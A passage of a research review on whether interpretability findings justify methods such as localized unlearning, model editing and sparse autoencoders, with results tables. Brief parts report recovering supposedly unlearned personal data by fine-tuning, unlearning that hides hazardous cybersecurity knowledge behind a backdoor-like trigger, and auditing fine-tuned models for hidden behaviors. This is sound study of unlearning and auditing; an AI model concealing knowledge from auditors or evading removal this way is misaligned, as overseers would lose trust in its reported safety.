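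4. Train the last two layers to answer questions, using a few of the people as examples. Among the rest, keep those whose details the model has memorized. Three groups supply the forget set and three the retain set.

They did this with OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, and scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models. Neither model memorized the data reliably with 1% or 2%, so 5% was the smallest share that worked.

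To measure localization, they gave every weight $i$ a score $s_i$ for how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. They then computed the AUC, which in this case is

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j), \quad i \text{ in the forget weights},\ j \text{ outside them}$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the method changed the forget weights no more selectively than any others. Boglioni and colleagues scored the changes in several ways and reported the most favorable score for each method.

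They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't try to localize anything. For comparison, they built OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the true forget weights. The table shows results for email addresses. The forget and retain scores are the percentages of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicted, so a good method scores low on forget and high on retain.

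| Method | 1B, forget | 1B, retain | 1B, AUC | 7B, forget | 7B, retain | 7B, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.911 |

The two methods that localize did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500 or 0.501 for every kind of personal data in both models. MemFlex still matched OracleGrad's forget and retain scores in the 7B model, so a method can do well on these tests while changing the wrong weights. The retain scores also understate some of the damage. After MemFlex, the 7B model ranked the right token first throughout the retain set, but it gave the correct answers a probability close to zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score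 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 28.8 points.

The AUC is a harsh test for methods that choose whole layers or modules. The forget weights are 15% of the eligible weights and are scattered at random, so every layer contains about the same share. AlphaEdit changes matrices in five layers, and about 15% of the weights it can change there are forget weights, so choosing a different layer could not have raised its score much. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can change, and it was no better. The low scores therefore show that these methods don't find the individual weights, but not that they would choose the wrong layer in an ordinary model, where facts may be less evenly spread.

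Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the information by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's personal data and prompting it 200 times for each of the 100 people in the forget set. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. For phone and license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. In the 7B model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, an exception that Boglioni and colleagues do not explain.

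### Two experiments with known locations, two answers

In LACUNA, a simple method called OracleGrad worked very well when it was given the right weights to change, while Lee and colleagues found that the right weights made no difference. The results may differ because LACUNA compared OracleGrad with methods that use other objectives, but did not report Lee and colleagues' control of running the same method on an equally large random set of weights. Some of OracleGrad's success could therefore come from its objective, gradient difference, or from changing only 15% of the weights. In the 7B model, OracleGrad also did worse than SimNPO on phone numbers, leaving 11.0% of their tokens predictable, compared with 1.1%.

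But location could matter more in LACUNA. Lee and colleagues trained the retain set into all the weights, including the vectors that later held the forget set, so restricting unlearning to those vectors gave the retained knowledge no special protection. LACUNA puts the two sets of people in separate weights, so OracleGrad never changes the weights that learned the retained details. LACUNA also tests whether the information can return, and the right location might affect that even if it doesn't affect the outputs immediately after unlearning.

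We think localized unlearning can work in principle, at least when training has kept the unwanted information separate from the rest, but the current tools for finding individual weights fail. Running the random control on LACUNA's models would show how much of OracleGrad's success depends on which weights it changes. Until someone does, the evidence that the principle holds is weaker than the evidence that the tools fail.

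### Testing a second borrowed intuition

If separation is what makes localized unlearning work, it should also help methods that don't localize. Interpretability researchers have long suspected that knowledge is harder to remove without damage when it is entangled with other knowledge, meaning that the two share structure inside the network. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, but not the model itself.

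In September 2026, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt reported in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* that they had trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, aiming to separate biology from everything else to different degrees. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During special training steps, biology articles updated only this reserved part, and the model processed a random 10% of the other articles without it. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. The share of special steps ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models.

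More special training did lead to more separation between the models' final-layer vectors for biology and for other topics, on three measures of distance. Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from all six models with three standard unlearning methods, which used no information about the reserved part. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology articles.

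Under two of the methods, WGA and RMU, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage as the most entangled one. Under the third, WDR, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. Damage also didn't always decrease with greater separation, since under RMU a model with only 20% special training did about as well as the most separated ones.

This is good evidence that the way a model is trained affects how cleanly engineers can later remove something from it, but it's less clear that entanglement is the reason. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too. Localization is a likely one, because the special training steps also concentrate biology knowledge in a small set of weights. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of entanglement and localization, although the unlearning methods had no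 information about where those weights were.

Engineers may do better to plan for unlearning before they train a model. Boglioni and colleagues similarly recommend that developers consider confining sensitive data to specific weights or modules from the start instead of searching for it later.

### Hidden or removed?

Most existing models had no such training, and unlearning often seems to leave the information in them. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled Microsoft study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten something, but altered questions and strategic prompts suggested they had not.

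In work for Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of publicly available models that had been through unlearning for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with those of the original model. Most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalized seem to work somewhat like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. A Chinese press report on the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), explains that the trigger is cybersecurity text, which disrupts the model's internal computation. It adds that many of the models did badly when they had to choose an answer by its letter, but still gave the text of the right answer the highest probability.

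Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, had found a similar pattern in the weights. They identified MLP vectors that each seem to encode a concrete concept, and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Ablating these vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This is some evidence that choosing the right weights to change can help unlearning in models whose developers did nothing to keep the knowledge separate.

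However, changing a single vector or neuron will often not be enough. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so other facts may depend on them too.

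## Superposition and the move from neurons to sparse autoencoders

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers must first choose which parts of the model to examine. The neuron is the obvious choice because it is the smallest part with its own output. But in the early 2020s, many interpretability researchers concluded that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, and that reading neurons one at a time would reveal little. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The conclusion about neurons thus determined the unit that later methods would use for monitoring, steering and tracing circuits. In October 2026, one of the researchers behind the original evidence argued that the field had misread it.

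### Cats, cars and dogs

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Its neuron 4e:55 responded strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and the deeper layers of InceptionV1 seemed to be full of them. Other image models had them too. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons in the classifier ResNet50, one that responded to lipstick and wild boars and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

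Such a neuron can have several explanations. It may detect something the images share, such as the round dial on clock faces and combination locks. Another possibility is that the network stores its concepts along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Each neuron could then take part in several concepts even if there are no more concepts than neurons, just as a step due north changes both coordinates on a map whose two axes run diagonally.

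A third explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. This works as long as the overlapping concepts rarely occur together.

The best-known evidence for superposition was a circuit, a group of connected neurons that carry out a computation together. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it in their 2020 article *Zoom In*. A car feature in InceptionV1 appeared to spread into neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They interpreted this as the network storing the car signal in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata disputes this reading in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and recalls that the car circuit was the only such circuit they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

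### The toy models tested whether superposition is possible

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic (2022) trained small networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training penalizes the difference between $x'$ and $x$. The smallest interesting case stores two features in one number. If $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, that number is the first feature minus the second.

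| Features | Stored number | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

The network recovers the features perfectly when only one is active and fails when both are. If each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active in only one input in 10,000. A network that used the number for the first feature alone would miss the second in one input in 100, so sharing the number is much better when features are rare. If both features were always active, sharing would fail on every input, and it would be better to store one of them accurately.

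This was a real test of whether superposition can occur, and the networks learned such arrangements through ordinary training, without anyone building them in. The paper also showed that, in certain limited cases, a network can compute with features in superposition. It concluded only that it had demonstrated superposition in a fairly natural setup, "suggesting this may also occur in practice". A toy model couldn't establish whether superposition explained the cat-and-car neuron, or most neurons in a language model.

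### Low scores for language-model neurons

Language models seemed even harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a small one-layer language model and concluded that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". A human rater scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

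These scores depend on both the neuron and the tool used to explain it. A low score could mean that the neuron mixes unrelated concepts or that the tool looked for the wrong thing. Cammarata describes a neuron from recent work that responds to the *Titanic*. It also seemed to respond in unrelated contexts, but in many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it considered only the text before the token.

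### A dictionary in place of the neurons

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary entry, a direction that researchers treat as a candidate feature. The function $f$ sets many of the numbers to zero. The standard training objective is

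$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the vector.

According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford text on SAEs, the guiding assumption behind this design is that networks store at least some of their features as directions that may overlap. The objective also assumes that only a few features are active at once. Researchers who read the dictionary as a list of the model's own features further assume that the model uses the sparse reconstruction that scores best on this objective.

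A made-up example shows how that last assumption can fail. Suppose a model has separate features for "dog" and "brown", stored as perpendicular directions of length one, and its data contains many brown dogs. An SAE with one entry for each feature reconstructs a brown dog as 1 × dog + 1 × brown, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a single "brown dog" entry of length one, halfway between the two directions, reconstructs it as $\sqrt 2$ × brown dog, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the second SAE has the lower loss on brown dogs, even though its dictionary doesn't match the model's features.

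SAEs nevertheless revealed features that researchers had missed. In small transformers, these included interpretable features for DNA sequences and legal language. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the model where the debate had started. The SAEs revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret.

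Until 2024, published work had covered fairly small language models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on large ones. Anthropic then trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and others did the same for GPT-4 and open models. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described a consensus that interpreting a model requires moving beyond the neuron as a unit.

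### Partly random SAEs score almost as well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked whether the usual measures of SAE quality show that an SAE has found real features. Their first test assumed that superposition is true. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

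When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, a popular variant, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a random dictionary of this size, the best match for a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.35. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

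So even in a world where superposition holds by construction, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

Nobody knows the true features of real models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had one part fixed at random values.

- **Frozen Decoder.** The dictionary entries are random directions and never change. The SAE learns only when to use them.
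- **Frozen Encoder.** The weights that decide which inputs activate each entry are random. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the dictionary.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The dictionary entries start as random directions and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

They trained these on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using a dictionary of 73,728 entries for Gemma. The table shows the scores they highlight.

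| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single entries and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Full training helps slightly on the first three measures and not at all on the fourth. Shrestha and colleagues got the same kind of result when they trained HINT with random image regions.

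These baselines are only partly random, however. Each one still trains the parts that are not frozen, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets an entry turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a large change in a space with thousands of dimensions. The partly random SAEs may therefore have learned some real features too. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current measures are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That is a problem for anyone who has cited such scores as evidence for superposition or for a particular dictionary.

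### Earlier comparisons with simple methods

SAEs had already done badly against simple methods in practical tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several of these results. In 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced the benchmark AxBench, where SAEs were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering. The difference between average activations did better at detection, and prompting the model worked best for steering. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on SAE features for more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary baselines. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes on the original activations detected harmful requests better than probes on SAE features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the DeepMind team wrote that its strategy had shifted over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering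 to problems where it could measure progress directly.

Supervised methods have an advantage in such comparisons because they are told which concept to look for, while SAEs are supposed to find concepts that nobody has listed. But SAEs also have to represent the model accurately, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how far the best ones fell short. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to compute is hard to get right, and that SAEs can be useful interpretability tools even if their reconstructions are poor.

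Researchers who trace circuits want a few units to account for a behavior, and SAE features had seemed to do this with far fewer units than the neurons they replaced. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs as the neuron baseline instead of the neurons' activations. Each entry of an MLP's output adds up contributions from every neuron in the layer, so it is a mixture even if the individual neurons are not. When they used the activations as the baseline, neurons were as sparse as SAE features.

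### Cammarata rereads the evidence

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Its argument about image models starts with feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. This technique had made neurons such as 4e:55 look strange. 高's (2026) Chinese press account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that InceptionV1's training data contains many dogs and cats, so the search can increase a neuron's activation by adding fur and whiskers that have little to do with what the neuron detects.

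Cammarata's team searched close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what suppresses a neuron. They concluded that 4e:55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the noses of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The supposed dog neurons in the famous circuit detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The car signal passes through them to both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

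The V-shape interpretation is better than a list of cats and cars because it also covers things missing from the list, such as flames. It could still be too broad, since an image contains many shapes and a broad enough label will fit almost any set of examples. Researchers could check by collecting V-shaped objects that weren't used to form the interpretation and counting how many fail to activate the neuron.

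The argument about the circuit is stronger because superposition makes a definite prediction there. If the network stores the car signal in a combination of dog neurons, a later part of the network must read that combination. Cammarata reports that nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Two training experiments test whether a shortage of neurons causes the mixing. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1's original design, the deep layers were still messy. With newer architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't explain the difference if the size stayed the same. But many newer image models, including ConvNeXt, have a residual stream, where the network can also store overlapping features. If the improvements included one, the overlap might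 have moved there.

The second experiment avoids this problem. 高 describes how Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1, which has no residual stream, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were all interpretable, and each covered a broader range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, in which any severe shortage of neurons leads them to represent arbitrary mixtures of features. But the toy models predict superposition only for rare features, and curves are common in images. A layer that detects particular animals or objects would be a harder test.

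### Do 90% of neurons have one job?

A neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing.

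Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends heavily on what counts as a single job. Cammarata thinks many neurons that look polysemantic are examples of recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would call it a mixture, even though each step is clearly connected to the last when you watch it develop. But a long enough chain of reasonable steps could connect almost anything.

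Counting poles separately also hides one form of superposition. In the two-feature example above, the stored number represents one feature when it is positive and the other when it is negative. Both poles would count as clean, even though one unit holds two unrelated features. Such a unit is still easy to interpret, so the 90% estimate can be encouraging for people who want to read neurons, but it doesn't settle how many neurons are in superposition.

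The models, tools and criteria all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not progress on a single scale.

### Describing a neuron well enough to predict it

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relies less on anyone's judgment of what belongs together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them, then tested what the descriptions could predict.

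A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy contrast, since a description as rough as "something about sailing" would exclude most of it. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulated values repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. Agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

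They also traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. But they acknowledge that some neurons "are genuinely polysemantic". Their best results are also for strong activations, roughly the top or bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

To show that the weaker activations matter less, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But as Bushnaq warned about SAEs, a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. Sparsity is also not evidence against superposition. It shows that the model needs few neurons for each token, and superposition works best when few features are active at a time.

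inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small experts and sends each token to a few of them, plus one shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert alone. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons that the model kept under their rule rose from about 8% to about 18%. In ordinary models, the share needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell as models grew, but the number of neurons rose.

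| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A researcher who wants to explain everything a large model does with one token would have to read hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clean each one is. This practical objection doesn't show that the neurons mix concepts. inneratom-ai also found that part of the apparent cleanness in two mixture-of-experts models came from how the models sort tokens between experts, but had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used.

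In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, and would like to see them repeated on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there.

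### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John". Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

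A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts should add something for both whenever it fires. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers another old objection to neurons, that each layer might use its own code.

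The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the J-lens, which translates output vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages gradients over many positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version also has to filter out spurious words. A contribution that doesn't correspond to any word could be missing from the count.

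In practice, neurons worked reasonably well for a tool that needs no training. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons using each neuron's description, strongest examples and J-lens readings. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

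### Superposition in the residual stream

The evidence for readable neurons doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is close to full capacity, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that the residual stream needs more compression, because the MLPs in every layer share it and each has more neurons than the stream has entries. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

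If this is right, the neuron results have limited consequences for SAEs, because researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons. An SAE trained there may still address a real problem, though the random baselines, which also used the residual stream, give reason to doubt how well it does so.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers also still work from the hypothesis. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that models use superposition and that neurons are polysemantic. Their paper appeared in August, two months before Cammarata's essay, so it is not a reply. It studies a predicted side effect of superposition. If many features share a small residual stream, some pairs of features should have connections that are useless or even harmful. Turner and colleagues write that they had previously lacked a trained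 transformer in which they could point to specific connections of this kind, and they trained a one-layer model to look for them. Four years after the toy models, researchers were still looking for basic consequences of superposition in very small language models.

### Untested, or tested with weak tools?

The claim that neurons are unreadable is more fairly described as tested with weak tools than as untested. In 2023, researchers examined neurons using human raters and automatic explanations, and reported the low scores they got. They mistakenly treated a low score as a property of the neuron, when it also depended on the method.

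The word "untested" fits better for the claim that superposition was the cause. The toy models showed that superposition can happen, and that result still stands. In real networks, the leading example was a single circuit, and the obvious next step was to check whether later neurons used the hidden signal. That check required better tools for tracing a signal through the network, but no new theory. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

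The decision to replace neurons with SAEs also depended on the claim that SAE features are better units than neurons. Researchers tested this claim, but the comparisons that Arora and colleagues examined used the wrong neuron baseline, which made SAEs look better than they were. A fair test would compare neurons, SAE features and random directions from the same model on the same prediction and simulation tasks.

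It is now fairly safe to say that many neurons in current language models are much more readable than the 2023 scores suggested, and standard SAE scores can't show that a dictionary matches the model. The 90% estimate is not settled. It comes from the company promoting the idea, and inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test it.

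## What the seven cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, engineers built a method on a way of interpreting a model before anyone had fully tested whether the interpretation supported that use. The table compares the cases, numbering the four links as before: (1) the measurement reflects the trained model, (2) the model uses what is measured, (3) the measurement indicates where or how to intervene, and (4) the method's gain comes from following the measurement.

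| Heuristic | Method built on it | Adopted | Decisive test | Link that failed | What survived | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saliency map shows which image regions a model relies on | Training models to look where people look (HINT, SCR) | 2019 | 2020 | 4 | The accuracy gain, as regularization | Yes, now often with attention instead of gradients |
| High attention marks a token worth keeping | Deleting tokens to save memory (H2O, SnapKV, FastV) | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | 3, on many image tasks | An advantage over random deletion for reading text in images | Yes, beside methods that estimate the loss directly |
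| A probe's direction is the concept's direction | Concept removal (word-embedding debiasing, INLP) | 2016 and 2020 | 2019 and 2022 | 3 | Linear removal based on class averages (LEACE) | Yes, including INLP |
| An accurate probe marks a good head to steer | Steering toward truthful answers (ITI) | 2023 | 2025 | 3, for edits other than ITI's own | The choice of heads for ITI itself | Yes |
| A strong causal trace marks the layer to edit | Model editing (ROME, MEMIT) | 2022 | 2023 | 3, for individual facts | The update rule, and a middle layer as the default | Yes, sometimes as an inherited default |
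| Localization finds the weights that hold unwanted information | Localized unlearning (MemFlex, WAGLE) | 2024 | 2025–26 | 3 and 4 | Choosing which stage of the computation to change | Yes |
| Single neurons mix unrelated concepts | Sparse autoencoders | 2023–24 | None yet, main challenge in 2026 | 1, in doubt | The demonstration that superposition can occur | Yes |

### Most failures lie between the analysis and the benchmark

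The third link failed in five of the seven cases. Interpretability researchers had often tested the first two, for example by randomizing a model's weights or by masking regions of an image. Engineers had tested the finished method on a benchmark. Neither kind of test showed whether the reading pointed to a better place to intervene than others. Meng and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tried ROME at different layers, but they compared only averages.

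In each of the first six cases, a group other than the method's developers ran the decisive test, only one to three years after the method appeared. None of the tests needed a new theory, and most consisted of running the same method with a different region, token, head, layer or weight. Practice has been slower to change, and all seven uses continue.

They continue partly because most of the methods, including HINT and ROME, still worked after their heuristics had failed. An engineer who had adopted either one for its results could keep getting them after the explanation turned out to be wrong.

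The harm from following a bad heuristic varied widely. With HINT, researchers spent effort collecting human attention maps that the gain didn't require. Relying on causal tracing lowered scores only a little on most datasets but by more than ten points on WikiBio, and FastV did worse than choosing tokens at random on most image tasks. The problem is most serious in unlearning, because private information can stay in the weights unnoticed.

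### Wrong, weak, badly measured or undecided

Not all seven heuristics are false. A heuristic can be wrong in one form and useful in another, so we sort specific claims here rather than whole cases.

Two claims look wrong on the present evidence. One is that HINT and SCR gained accuracy because they taught models to look at the right regions, but random regions gave the same gain. The other is that a fact's own causal trace shows where to edit that fact. *Golden Layers*, by Datta and colleagues, cites follow-up work that confirmed in further models that it does not.

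*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that, in models that take speech as input, layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. In the audio part of these models, tracing selected the same late layers whether the edit was anchored on the first or the last word of the subject, but edits anchored on the first word, where the effect was stronger, scored higher. However, this compares a few positions and layers using averages over many facts, so it supports tracing as a way to choose a default, which Hase and colleagues never ruled out.

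That weaker claim, that the average trace points to a reasonable region of the model, belongs with the heuristics that are weak but useful. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the traced layers in Gemma 3 with editing the last three layers, a rule that needs no analysis. Editing the traced layers scored higher by less than half a point on each of the three standard measures. On finer-grained versions of two of these measures, it scored 4.1 points higher for generalization and 2.4 points lower for leaving other knowledge unchanged.

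Attention weights are also a weak but useful guide to which tokens to delete, at least when a model has to read text in an image. Probe accuracy is a similarly weak but useful guide to which layer to steer, since the correlations across layers were positive but moderate. An engineer can reasonably use such heuristics to narrow a search, but problems arise when they replace the search.

Concept removal is the clearest case of a sound idea carried out with a poor method. Deleting a direction works well enough against linear classifiers when the direction is computed from class averages instead of taken from a trained probe. Localized unlearning may be similar, if a random control, which LACUNA still lacks, shows that choosing the right weights matters.

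Two questions are still open: how much superposition there is in the neurons of real language models, and the older question of whether attention weights explain a prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate over attention neither proved nor disproved that the weights are explanations, and that theory does not definitively support either side. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly points out that Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply showed only that the existing experiments were not enough to reject attention as an explanation, not that attention is one.

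### How often do methods build on interpretability findings?

Seven cases can't show how common such dependencies are. The best evidence on that comes from Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, consisting of those published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on language processing, and all the papers they cite or are cited by. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom don't work on interpretability.

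To see how other researchers use the findings, they took the ten most cited interpretability and analysis papers and looked for papers outside the subfield that were "highly influenced" by them, a label that the search engine Semantic Scholar assigns automatically. They found 456, and two of the researchers coded the themes of these papers by hand. More than a third, at least 150 papers, proposed new methods.

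This is good evidence that findings about models are used to design methods, but it doesn't show how many of those findings were untested. Mosbach and colleagues coded titles and abstracts, which rarely reveal whether a paper's design choices depend on a finding or the paper just mentions it. They also define the subfield broadly, and neither of their two examples depends on locating anything inside a network. The first is methods for choosing the sample answers in a prompt, which cite an analysis of how such samples help. The second is methods for reducing bias, which cite datasets of stereotypes.

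The most successful work in the field seems to depend less on these findings. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Orgad and colleagues read the study as showing that the influence is mostly conceptual, because most citations don't credit a change to a model's training, design or evaluation. The 150 method papers are compatible with this reading, since even a minority of a very large number of citations can come from many method papers.

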